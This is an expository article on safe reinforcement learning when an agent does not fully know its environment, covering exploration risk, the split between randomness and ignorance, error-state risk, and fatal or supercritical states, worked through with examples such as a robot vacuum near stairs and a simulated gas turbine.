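# Safety risks in reinforcement learning when the agent does not fully know its environment: classifications, safety criteria and methods

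## What a reinforcement learning agent does not know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from the consequences of its own actions. The agent tries an action, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the step. Over many steps it shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. In supervised learning, by contrast, people supply examples of the right answer. Reinforcement learning suits problems where the goal is easy to state but the way to reach it is not. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives chess as an example.

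The safety problem arises because the agent acts before it learns, so it can do damage before it has any data on what causes damage. A bad experiment in computer chess loses a game, but one on a robot can do more harm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns that unsafe interactions can damage objects or hardware before the agent has learned to behave reliably.

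### The standard model

Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Take a robot vacuum cleaner that has to cross a landing at the top of a staircase to reach its charging dock, and divide the floor into small squares. The MDP then has these parts:

- The states, S: every square the robot can stand on, plus "at the foot of the stairs".
- The actions, A: move one square forward, back, left or right.
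- The transition function, T: for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. On a worn carpet, "forward" might move the robot one square with probability 0.95 and leave it where it was with probability 0.05.
- The reward function, R: the number that each step earns. Here every ordinary move earns −1, so that short routes score better than long ones, and a fall down the stairs earns −100.

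"Markov" means that the probabilities in T depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got to its square.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An episode is one run from the starting square to the dock or to a fall. After each episode, somebody carries the robot back to the start, which is called a reset. A reset takes no effort in a simulator, so it is easy to forget how much it assumes. On a real landing, a reset does not repair a broken wheel or anything the robot damaged when it fell.

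The agent's usual aim is to maximise its expected return. The return adds up the rewards of an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that docks in three moves has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. A robot that falls on its second move has −1 − 90 = −91. If the fall comes on the twentieth move instead, the return is only about −22, although the robot is just as broken. The same thing happens when designers record harm in a separate signal, called a cost, and discount that: as *Physical AI* notes, later violations then weigh less.

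If the agent knew T and R in full, it could calculate the best policy and would never need to experiment. Reinforcement learning is for cases where the agent has to estimate some of T and R from experience.

### Why ordinary exploration ignores danger

A common kind of agent estimates the return that will follow each action in each state, and corrects the estimate each time it tries that action there. To correct its estimates for actions that look poor, it must sometimes take them, which is called exploration. The simplest method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

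Nothing in that recipe refers to harm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". Suppose the shortest route to the dock on the landing runs along the drop for 20 squares, and ε is 0.1. The robot acts at random one time in ten, and one of its four actions takes it over the edge, so the chance of a fall is 2.5% per move. Over 20 moves, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Even a robot that has learned perfect estimates, including how bad a fall is, runs this risk, because its random actions ignore those estimates.

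The risk is greater early in learning. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, so the moves the robot has tried soon have negative estimates, while the estimate for the untried step over the edge is still zero. Once the robot has tried the other three actions on a square beside the drop, it will step over the edge even with ε set to zero, because its lack of data makes that step look like the best option.

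García and Fernández write that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state as undesirable. Some of those visits end in traps, situations from which the agent can no longer reach good performance. Their survey also describes a method that tries to learn danger as the probability of ending in an error state. This method has the same problem, because the agent must reach error states repeatedly (the survey's examples are helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies) before the estimate is useful.

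More purposeful exploration does not obviously help. Rmax, a well-known strategy, gives every unfamiliar state the highest possible value, so the agent seeks out states it has not yet seen. This is an efficient way to learn the environment but, as the survey observes, arguably an unsafe one. Other researchers treat unfamiliarity as a sign of risk and let a teacher choose the action whenever the agent meets a state it does not recognise. Whether the agent should explore an unfamiliar state or get help depends on what information it is missing.

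### What can be unknown

Five things can be missing, and they call for different remedies.

- The transition probabilities. The robot has no figure for how often its wheels skid on the polished boards beside the stairs.
- The rewards or costs. The robot can tell that it has scratched a wall, but nothing has marked the scratch as bad.
- The rule to be respected. The family wants the robot out of the nursery and has never told it so.
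- The current state. A parked van hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car.
- Features missing from the model altogether. The car's model has no place for the fact that driving through a puddle soaks people on the pavement.

Theorists have studied unknown transition probabilities most closely because this case fits easily into the MDP, with the right list of states and only some wrong numbers. García and Fernández trace the errors to noisy data, too few examples, and environments that change while the policy is running. With too few examples, the agent can badly misjudge a risk. If the true skid rate is 5% per move, the robot has a 36% chance of making 20 moves without skidding, so a clean record of that length proves little. More data would give a better estimate of the rate but would not stop the skidding. Researchers call the uncertainty that data can reduce epistemic, and the randomness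 that remains aleatoric.

The example of the robot that scratches a wall comes from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), which distinguishes observing an effect from recognising it as harmful. A better camera would show the robot the scratch more clearly but would not give it a reason to avoid making another. The robot needs a signal about what people mind, which has to come from people, either directly or through a cost function that somebody has thought to define.

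The agent may also not know a rule it has to follow. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez distinguish explicit constraints, which have a formula that a computer can check at each step, from implicit ones, which have no accurate formula because the system is too complex. "Stay below 0.3 metres per second" is an explicit constraint. For an implicit constraint, the agent has to learn a function that judges whether an action is acceptable in a given state. It needs examples of both acceptable and unacceptable actions to do this, and unless someone supplies the unacceptable ones, it has to try such actions itself while exploring.

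Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, published the example of the hidden pedestrian in an interview about a textbook on decision making. Researchers use the term partial observability when sensors reveal only part of the state. This is different from a missing feature. A car whose model includes pedestrians can slow down in case one is standing behind the van. If the model has no variable for splashed pedestrians, the car cannot take the risk of splashing someone into account, so driving fast through the puddle is the best action under that model because it saves time.

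Missing features also distort the estimates that the agent does learn. Suppose the landing is wet one day in ten, and the robot skids on 20% of its moves when the floor is wet and never when it is dry. If its model has no variable for wetness, it will learn a skid rate of 2%. That rate is too high for dry days and far too low for wet ones, and more data collected in the same way will only make the robot more confident in it.

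Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why designers leave such things out: side effects are hard to identify in advance, systems are used in different places from where they were tested, and users differ in what they mind. They also argue that a side effect does not always mean the goal was badly chosen. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. Avoiding obstacles was the right goal, but the cars lacked information about transitions, namely that edging forward startles the birds. Their developers later added it.

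### Harm while learning and harm after deployment

A robot that falls down the stairs in its first week of practice usually does so for a different reason than one that falls a year after its sale. Harm during learning comes mostly from exploration, while harm after deployment comes from whatever the agent still had wrong when learning stopped, or from changes in the world since then.

On the landing, with ε at 0.1, the robot on the short route falls in about 40% of its training runs. Without random actions, the same policy reaches the dock every time, as long as the floor doesn't change. A route one square further from the drop takes two extra moves, so it is worse to deploy on that floor. It is much better for training, because along nearly all of it, no single random action can cause a fall.

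Reporting only the final policy's safety leaves out violations during training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning methods, measures both. In each task the agent earns a reward and also incurs a cost, which should stay below 25 per episode. Training lasts 500 million steps. The safety score for training is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, averaged over all of training and divided by the limit. For example, a method whose cost is 75 for the first half of training and 20 for the second half would score (50 ÷ 25) × ½ = 1. This means it exceeded the limit by an average of 25 over training, although its final cost of 20 is within the limit.

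In a task where a simulated humanoid must walk forward without breaking a speed limit, all four methods in this comparison ended training within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier. The fourth, FOCOPS, barely learned the task, so staying within the limit was not much of an achievement. P3O, which learned fastest on average across the tasks, also had the largest violations in all but one of them, and on the humanoid task its average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself. In two navigation tasks, every method noticeably exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues give the same explanation as the 2015 survey, that the agent has to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. Four methods on one benchmark are too few to support a general rule, but they show that final scores can hide most of the harm done during training.

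All of this took place in a simulator, where an overshoot hurts nobody. Simulation is a good way to avoid harm during learning for many robots, but Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that simulators are also built by people and have the same omissions as other models. An agent trained in a simulated house without wet floors can still fall on them in a real house. Some omissions are discovered only through wide use. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it, a problem that emerged only once the machines were used in Asian homes.

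### What "safe reinforcement learning" covers

Researchers most often start from García and Fernández's definition of safe reinforcement learning. They define it as the process of learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" while the agent learns, after it is deployed, or both.

The definition is deliberately broad, and each "and/or" widens it. A method that crashes a hundred helicopters during training qualifies if its final policy respects the safety constraints in deployment, and so does a method that never crashes during training. The survey notes that most methods that build risk into the agent's objective aim to produce a safe final policy, with little regard for safety during training. Tomilin and colleagues (2026) cite the survey for a stricter requirement, that agents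 meet safety requirements during both learning and deployment. Their results on a humanoid task indicate that several established methods do not meet this standard.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find the definition too narrow in another way. They count four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance under varied conditions, obedience to constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and acceptance of human intervention. The 2015 wording covers the first two. Their version keeps that wording and adds the other two as requirements, although they doubt that an emergency stop alone makes an agent safe. For an agent with incomplete knowledge, the additions stay close to the original definition. An agent whose objective omits the scratched wall does not know that the scratch matters, and human intervention is one of the few ways it could find out.

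None of these definitions specifies a number or a method, so applying them to the robot on the landing still requires answering three questions. What kinds of risk does the robot face, given that an unlucky skid, an untried edge and an unstated rule are so different? Should "safe" mean that the robot never falls, that it falls in fewer than one crossing in a thousand, or that it doesn't fall under any skid rate that the data so far allow? How can its designers reduce the risk, and what must they assume about the house for their method to work?

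## Randomness in the environment and ignorance about it

A robot may fall down the stairs and break because it skids on polished boards or because it steps over an edge it has never tried. In the first case, it may have known its exact skid rate and been unlucky, while in the second it lacked a fact that somebody could have told it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) connects the growing interest in distinguishing randomness from ignorance to safety requirements, among other practical concerns.

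### Definitions

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on the uncertainty of classifiers, defines aleatoric uncertainty as what remains for somebody who knows the true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty as not knowing those probabilities. The same definitions apply to an MDP. A designer who knows that "forward" works 95% of the time on the worn carpet still cannot be sure that the next move will work, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. A designer who has watched 20 moves and cannot tell whether the success rate is 95% or 85% has epistemic uncertainty as well.

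García and Fernández call aleatoric uncertainty "inherent uncertainty", because it comes from the random nature of the system. Their "parameter uncertainty" means that some parameters of the MDP are not known exactly. This is only part of epistemic uncertainty, because it covers only cases where the designers have listed the right states and are unsure of the numbers. If a car's model has no variable for splashed pedestrians, that gap is epistemic uncertainty but not parameter uncertainty.

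### Two bridges

Suppose a robot can cross a stream by either of two bridges. Bridge A collapses with probability 0.1 on each crossing, independently of earlier crossings. Bridge B is either rotten, in which case it collapses on the first crossing, or sound, in which case it never collapses. Based on its evidence, the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to bridge B being rotten.

| | Bridge A | Bridge B |
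|---|---|---|
| Risk of a single crossing | 10% | 10% |
| Risk of a collapse within 20 crossings | 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88% | 10% |
| Risk of the next crossing after one safe crossing | 10% | 0 |
| Risk of a crossing after an inspection | 10% | 0 or 100% |

The difference doesn't matter for a robot that will cross only once and cannot inspect the bridges. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes the same point about a single toss of a coin that may not be fair, where the two kinds of uncertainty combine into one uncertainty about the result. The difference matters when the robot can repeat the action or find something out first. An inspector can make B safe to use by closing it if it is rotten. On A, the inspector can only confirm the 10% risk, and the remedy is to build a better bridge or cross less often.

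The difference also matters when many robots depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose 20 buyers each have a bridge and send one robot across it once. On average, the buyers lose two robots in total with either kind of bridge. If the bridges are like A, losing all 20 robots is practically impossible. If they are like B and share one design, which is either faulty or not, there is a 10% chance of losing every robot.

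### Where the 2015 survey makes the distinction

García and Fernández sort the methods of safe reinforcement learning into a tree with two main branches.

- Methods that change what the agent optimises:
  - worst-case criteria, which choose the policy with the best return if things go as badly as they can;
  - risk-sensitive criteria, which trade the return against a measure of risk, such as its variance or the probability of reaching an error state;
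  - constrained criteria, which maximise the return while some other quantity stays within a limit;
  - other criteria, mostly from finance, such as value at risk.
- Methods that change how the agent explores:
  - outside knowledge, in the form of initial training, demonstrations or a teacher's advice;
  - risk-directed exploration, in which a risk measure makes some actions more likely to be tried than others.

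The branches overlap. García and Fernández point out that changing the objective also changes how the agent explores, and that the same risk measure belongs under constrained criteria if the policy must satisfy it, but under exploration if it only influences the agent's choices.

The tree separates inherent from parameter uncertainty only under the worst-case criterion. The worst case can be the worst outcome that chance can produce in a known environment (inherent uncertainty, as with bridge A) or the worst environment among those the agent still considers possible (parameter uncertainty, as with bridge B).

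The survey also covers ignorance elsewhere, without naming it. Under constrained criteria, it describes a requirement that the expected return exceed a threshold with a probability of at least 1 − ε. A policy's expected return in a known MDP is a fixed number, so this probability can only come from ignorance about the MDP. Ignorance also triggers the method, mentioned earlier, that hands unfamiliar states to a teacher. García and Fernández give the agent's level of knowledge about a state as an example of a risk measure that would suit any task. Researchers have measured this knowledge by the distance to familiar states, by the number of times the agent has revised its estimates for the state, or by the gap between its highest and lowest estimates for the available actions. The last measure is doubtful, since a small gap can also mean that the actions are equally good.

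The other criteria can miss a danger entirely if they don't distinguish randomness from ignorance. A risk-sensitive agent that penalises variance in the return will be careful on bridge A, where the return varies from crossing to crossing. On bridge B the return doesn't vary, whether the bridge is sound or rotten. If the agent assumes the likelier model, that the bridge is sound, it calculates zero variance and finds nothing to penalise. A constraint can also miss the danger. If the limit is a 15% risk per crossing, B passes because its average risk is 10%, although its real risk is either zero or 100%.

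A later survey, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), repeats the four groups of criteria and still does not divide the worst case. It treats robust reinforcement learning, which deals with an uncertain model, as a neighbouring field with a different problem. This is a reasonable way to limit a survey of constraints, but an agent on an unfamiliar bridge has both problems, because it has to respect a limit in an environment it doesn't know.

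### Cases that blur the line

Apparent randomness may come from a variable that nobody has measured. Suppose bridge A in fact fails whenever the river is high, which happens one day in ten. Without a river gauge, the robot would estimate a 10% risk of failure however many times it crossed, but with one it could predict each failure. *JUCAL* notes that people can reduce "irreducible" uncertainty by measuring additional features. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could largely predict, and concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are distinct only within a chosen model.

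The choice of model also changes the calculated risk. If the river stays at one level all day, 20 crossings on the same day carry a 10% risk, as on bridge B, while 20 crossings on separate days carry a risk of about 88%. A robot that treats the collapses as random will badly misjudge the single-day risk and have no reason to look for a gauge.

A Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a probability and updates these probabilities as data come in. To predict the next step, it averages over the environments, which gives 0.1 for both bridges. That number is correct for one crossing. But if the agent planned 20 crossings as if 0.1 were a fixed property of the bridge, it would give B the 88% figure that is correct only for A. It would also assign no value to an inspection, because it would assume there was nothing left to learn. An agent that keeps its hypotheses separate and plans for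 how its beliefs will change avoids both errors, but this takes much more computation.

The agent's hypotheses may also all be false. Suppose the robot considers only "rotten" and "sound", while the real bridge weakens with use and will fail at the fifteenth crossing. After one safe crossing, the robot rules out "rotten" and becomes certain that the bridge is sound. It calculates that it has no epistemic uncertainty left, and the next 13 crossings seem to confirm this. Bayes' rule cannot correct the mistake, because it multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the general point that a Bayes-optimal action is the best one given the agent's beliefs, which implies nothing about whether those beliefs match reality.

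Bickford Smith and colleagues think the two-way distinction is too simple for how researchers use it. They say people have used "epistemic" for several different quantities, and have confused a model's uncertainty with its accuracy and with the scatter in the data. They propose starting from a decision and its possible losses. Uncertainty is then the loss the agent expects from its best available action, and the reducible part is the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss.

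In the bridge example, suppose a collapse causes a loss of 100 and a detour by road causes a loss of 5. Crossing either bridge has an expected loss of 10, so the robot takes the detour. If it can inspect B without loss, it will cross in the 90% of cases where the bridge is sound and take the detour in the rest, for an expected loss of 0.5. Inspection therefore reduces the expected loss by 4.5 for B and by nothing for A. This reduction preserves the useful part of the distinction and measures it in units of harm. Calculating it still relies on the robot's beliefs, so it would not have revealed the danger of the bridge that weakens with use.

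### How agents estimate the two separately

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that all learn the same task from different starting weights or different parts of the data. Where data are plentiful, the members should agree. Where data are scarce, each fills the gap in its own way. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the ensemble as a probability distribution over value estimates:

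F(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ δ(Qᵢ(s, ·))

Here Qᵢ(s, ·) lists the return that member i predicts for each action in state s, and δ puts all the weight on that list. The distribution therefore gives each of the N members' predictions equal weight. The method then builds a set of plausible values from this distribution and looks for a policy that does well across the set.

Researchers often handle aleatoric uncertainty with distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the full distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. The agent can do this by learning quantiles, such as the return that 10% of runs fall below.

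Ten ideal networks show how the two fit together. On bridge A, all ten predict a collapse with probability 0.1. On bridge B, nine predict that it will certainly hold and one that it will certainly fall. A standard formula measures this with entropy, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin:

total entropy − average entropy of the members = disagreement

The total uncertainty is 0.47 bits for both bridges, since the average prediction is the same. On A, each member has 0.47 bits of uncertainty and the disagreement is zero. On B, the members have no uncertainty and the disagreement is 0.47 bits. Real networks don't behave this neatly, because nothing forces an untrained ensemble to split nine to one on a bridge it has never seen. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that with limited data, the formula can be very inaccurate at estimating how much uncertainty further data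 would remove.

A third approach needs only one network. Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*, train theirs to output four numbers, three of which (α, β and ν) give the estimates. Aleatoric uncertainty is β/(α − 1), and epistemic uncertainty is the same quantity divided by ν, which acts like a count of the evidence. With α = 3 and β = 4, the aleatoric estimate is 2. The epistemic estimate is also 2 when ν is 1, and falls to 0.1 when ν is 20. This takes little computation, but any error in the aleatoric estimate carries over to the epistemic one unless ν compensates for it. Rajakrishnan and colleagues use the epistemic estimate to choose which experiences the agent replays more often. They repeat only those that earned a reward, so the scheme speeds up learning but gives no extra practice with accidents.

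*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses both estimates to decide when a learning car should hand over to an expert program. The car must get through junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its epistemic estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble about the worst outcomes of each action. Its aleatoric estimate is the spread of the bad outcomes for the action it is about to take. The expert takes over when either estimate is high compared with recent values.

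The best version, which let the expert drive for five steps at a time, raised the success rate from 0.67 to 0.74 in fairly dense traffic and from 0.55 to 0.61 in the densest. When the same estimates triggered expert control for single steps, success was 0.67 and 0.53, no better than without advice. The estimates alone therefore did not produce the gain, and none of the published comparisons disables one trigger to measure the other's contribution. The study also counts a junction with a blocked view as aleatoric, because more training will not reveal a hidden car. A slower approach might reveal it, as in the river gauge example.

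### A separation that did not hold up

Buses on the same line tend to bunch together because a late bus finds more passengers waiting, which makes it later still, while the one behind catches up. In *Disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks in bus fleet control*, Zhang and Zheng (2026) trained an agent to decide how long to hold each bus at each stop. Their simulated line has 22 stops, a departure every six minutes from both ends, and random passenger arrivals and travel speeds.

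Their method, RE-SAC, adds two penalties to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. For epistemic uncertainty, it lowers the estimated value of an action when the networks in an ensemble (ten by default) disagree about it. For aleatoric uncertainty, it subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the networks' weights. Small weights are meant to give a smoother value function, which changes less when noise pushes the bus into a slightly different state.

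In the first version of the paper, RE-SAC reached a total reward of about −400,000, compared with −550,000 for SAC (closer to zero is better). With the ensemble penalty alone, training collapsed and the reward fell to −1.2 million. Zhang and Zheng concluded that the ensemble had treated traffic noise as a lack of data, which made its estimates far too pessimistic even in familiar situations. They also concluded that the second penalty prevented this.

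One weakness of that explanation is that, at any one update, the weight penalty is the same for every state and action. It cannot mark a chaotic stop as noisier than a quiet one, so it doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty, whatever its effect on training.

A revised version of the paper drops the claim. After two more training runs, the order stayed the same, with average scores of −435,000 for RE-SAC with ten networks, −504,000 for SAC and −926,000 for the ensemble penalty alone, where one of the three runs collapsed. But in a controlled test, the full method did worse with the weight penalty than without it in every run. Using the ensemble's lowest prediction in the learning target had made the estimates too pessimistic, and using the average instead improved both the estimates and the reward. The revision describes its result as "not a demonstrated dual-uncertainty decomposition". It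 also tests a simple rule, with no learning, that holds a bus if it is closer to the bus in front than to the one behind. In a single run, this rule scored −437,000, about as well as the best trained agents.

In other studies too, a method with one part labelled "aleatoric" and another labelled "epistemic" can outperform its rivals for reasons unrelated to the labels, so a fair test has to compare its estimates with known values.

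### When the estimates mislead

Tests on image classifiers suggest that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty (randomness) and epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) often overlap. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did, although unfamiliarity is supposed to be epistemic. Epistemic estimates also predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones did. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes recent doubts about whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be cleanly separated in large models.

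Ensembles also fail to reveal the missing variables discussed earlier. If no member has a variable for a wet floor, all of them will converge on the same 2% skid rate, and they will agree even though none of them accounts for the wet floor.

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, compared learned distributions of returns with the real ones for 33 agents trained on simplified Atari games with three common distributional algorithms. Prasad repeatedly restarted the simulator from the same saved moment, took each of the agent's two preferred actions 2,000 times, and recorded what happened. The audit looked for situations in which the learned distributions implied a trade-off in risk, meaning that neither action was better all the way from the unluckiest outcomes to the luckiest. In these situations, a cautious agent might choose differently from one that considers only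 averages.

The replays refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest trade-offs that the agents had learned, depending on the game and the algorithm, and confirmed none. For one algorithm, Prasad also shuffled the predicted trade-offs at random among the situations, and the refutation rate rose only from 79% to 81%. In Breakout, for example, all 2,000 replays ended with the same return once the ball was irretrievably lost, but the network still predicted a wide spread.

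To test whether the audit itself was at fault, Prasad built a corridor in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed reward and a gamble with the same average. There the audit confirmed 97% of the predicted trade-offs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true risks. The same kind of network can therefore learn risk accurately when the environment is simple and displays the size of each gamble. In the games, the spread seems to have come mostly from the training process.

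Relying on the estimates had mixed results. Prasad tested situations where one action was clearly safer, as measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst 10% of cases. In Breakout, an agent using the learned distributions picked the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for an agent that ignored risk. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Prasad found nothing in the agents' outputs that a user could use to determine whether the estimates would help or hurt in a given game. Averaging five networks lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 57% in one game but only from 100% to 98% in another.

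This kind of check is hard to do on a real robot, which cannot start 2,000 times from the same square on the landing. Fewer repeats can be worse than none, as in an earlier attempt at Prasad's audit that used 200 replays and a fixed threshold. It confirmed two-thirds of the predicted trade-offs, but all of those confirmations were due to noise.

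## Fatal transitions, traps and mistakes that cannot be undone

A fall down the stairs breaks a robot whether it skidded by chance or went over an edge it had never tried before. Some classifications of risk therefore ignore the cause and identify which states the agent must avoid and which it can still return from. The best-known versions date from 2005 to 2012, and they classify some very simple cases differently.

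### The probability of ending in an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, begin with a set of error states, which are dangerous or undesirable and end the episode. On the landing, the foot of the stairs is the only one. The risk of a state x under a policy π is the probability that an agent starting there ends up in an error state:

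ρ(x) = P(the agent reaches an error state | it starts in x and follows π)

The robot that takes the short route and acts at random one time in ten faces a risk of about 40% at the start and about 22% halfway along.

The agent can learn the probability of ending in an error state in the same way as it learns returns. It receives a signal of 1 if an episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, and without discounting, the expected sum of this signal is exactly that probability. Geibel and Wysotzki keep this signal separate from the reward. In a chemical plant, the return represents the yield, and they think it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in it when human lives are affected. A large penalty would make explosions rarer, but the operators could not tell from it how likely explosions still were.

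Their algorithm maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the expected return, ρ is the risk and ξ is a weight. It starts with ξ at zero, so only risk counts, and raises ξ in small steps until the risk in some state passes a chosen limit. They first tried it on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states, where 21% of moves go in a wrong direction. The risk limit was 13%. The policy with the highest return put two of the 25 non-error squares over the limit, while the algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with no square over it. In a variant that discounts the risk, which led to the same policy, this weight is equivalent to a penalty of 1/0.64, or about 1.6, for entering an error state, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The penalty followed from the level of risk the designers chose to accept.

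In a second test, a controller had to keep the outflow of a tank close to 0.8 and the level between 0.25 and 0.75 despite random inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an algorithm that can penalise variability in the return, but making it more or less cautious made no difference. As on bridge B, the danger did not show up as variation in the return, because holding the outflow at exactly 0.8 gives a perfect return on every run, however often the level leaves its limits.

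To learn the risk function ρ, however, the agent has to reach error states repeatedly. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) tested the method on a simulated helicopter that had to hover. The agent started from a policy that did not crash and needed about 3,000 of its 5,000 episodes to learn ρ. Crashes became much rarer only after that. On a pole-balancing task, it needed about 6,000 of 12,000 episodes.

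Their own method treats unfamiliar states as risky. The agent keeps a memory of states it has handled. A new state has a risk of 0 if it is close enough to a remembered one and 1 otherwise. When the risk is 1, a trusted baseline policy takes over. The agent looks for improvements by adding random changes to its actions. With small changes the helicopter never crashed, but it hovered poorly. Getting near the best return required larger changes, which led to some crashes.

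This agent can recognise danger without crashing first, but only if no familiar state is an error state and the baseline can rescue it from the unfamiliar ones. In a parking task, García and Fernández tripled the steering noise after the car had built up its memory. The car then kept hitting the wall, even with exploration switched off.

### States from which harm is certain

An error state is easy to recognise once the agent is in it. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to mark the states just before it, where nothing has gone wrong yet but nobody can prevent it any more. Their definitions build on one another:

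- A transition is fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ. An action is fatal if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition.
- A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. An action is supercritical if it has any chance of leading to a supercritical state.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action there is fatal or supercritical. An action is critical if it is neither fatal nor supercritical but has some chance of leading to a critical state.
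- A state is safe if it is neither critical nor supercritical. An action is safe if it is neither fatal, supercritical nor critical.

A safe policy takes only safe actions in safe states, and from every critical state it returns to a safe state in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition.

If τ is −50 and the landing is dry, so that the wheels never skid, the squares beside the drop are critical because one of the four moves there is fatal. The squares one row further in are safe, although moving towards the drop from them is a critical action. A robot with its front wheels already over the edge is in a supercritical state, even though its last reward was an ordinary −1.

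The words "any chance" make the definitions very strict. If a robot on the squares beside the drop goes over the edge once in a million moves, whatever it does, those squares become supercritical. If every square in the house has this risk, no state is safe. The definitions therefore work best for machines that behave almost deterministically.

The test case is BurnSim, a simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the agent lowers the fuel f by 0.05, keeps it, or raises it by 0.05, and f stays between 0 and just under 1. The humming h and the reward follow from the new fuel level:

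new h = max(2 × new f × old h, new f ÷ 5)

reward = 4f² − ((h − f ÷ 5) ÷ 5)²

A transition is fatal if its reward is below −1. Suppose the turbine is at fuel 0.9 and humming 3. The reward formula gives 2.9 for this state, so nothing looks wrong. An alarmed operator now cuts the fuel as fast as possible:

| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.92 |
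| 2 | 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.24 | −3.60 |

The third step is fatal, and no other policy avoids this. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, so any policy that burns more fuel produces humming above 12.24. Extra fuel earns extra reward, but even at the maximum of 0.95, a humming of 12.24 gives a reward of about −2.2. The starting state is therefore supercritical.

A fatal transition can also be unavoidable from much quieter states. The humming decreases only once the fuel is below 0.5, which takes nine steps from 0.9. By the same calculation, a turbine at fuel 0.9 can no longer avoid a fatal transition if its humming is 0.75. The reward in that state is within 0.02 of the highest possible at that fuel level, but the fatal transition comes eight steps later.

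To foresee such states, the agent uses a safety function, which estimates the lowest single reward that will follow if the agent takes a given action and then follows a backup policy. In the example, if the agent cuts the fuel and the backup policy keeps cutting it, the correct estimate is about −33, the reward at the eighth step. The agent learns the function from its own earlier runs by fitting a quadratic curve to nearby data.

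The backup policy takes over when the agent reaches an unknown state and cannot pick a safe action, and it leads the system back to familiar ground. An existing plant may already have a controller that can do this. Otherwise the agent can learn a backup policy from recorded data, with a changed version of the usual equation for the value of an action:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

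Here Q is the lowest single reward the agent has still to receive if it chooses well and has the worst possible luck. An agent that maximises this Q takes a fatal step only if it has no alternative, whereas one that maximises the sum of rewards may accept a fatal step in exchange for many good ones.

Exploration then proceeds in levels, with the starting state at level 0. A new state that the agent finds by trying an action is one level higher than the state it came from, while a new state reached under the backup policy stays at the same level. The agent tries every action that looks safe on one level before moving to the next, so the safety function seldom has to extrapolate far beyond its data.

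Hans and colleagues ran two experiments, and neither produced a fatal transition. In the first, the backup policy was a simple rule that raises the fuel level when it is at 0.4 or below and lowers it otherwise. In the second, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 transitions generated by a teacher. Two standard algorithms then computed final policies from the exploration data. These policies earned average rewards of 1.164 and 1.166 in the first experiment and 1.132 and 1.166 in the second, against an optimum of 1.166. They did better than the simple backup rule, which on its own ends up alternating between fuel levels of 0.40 and 0.45 and earns only about 0.73 per step.

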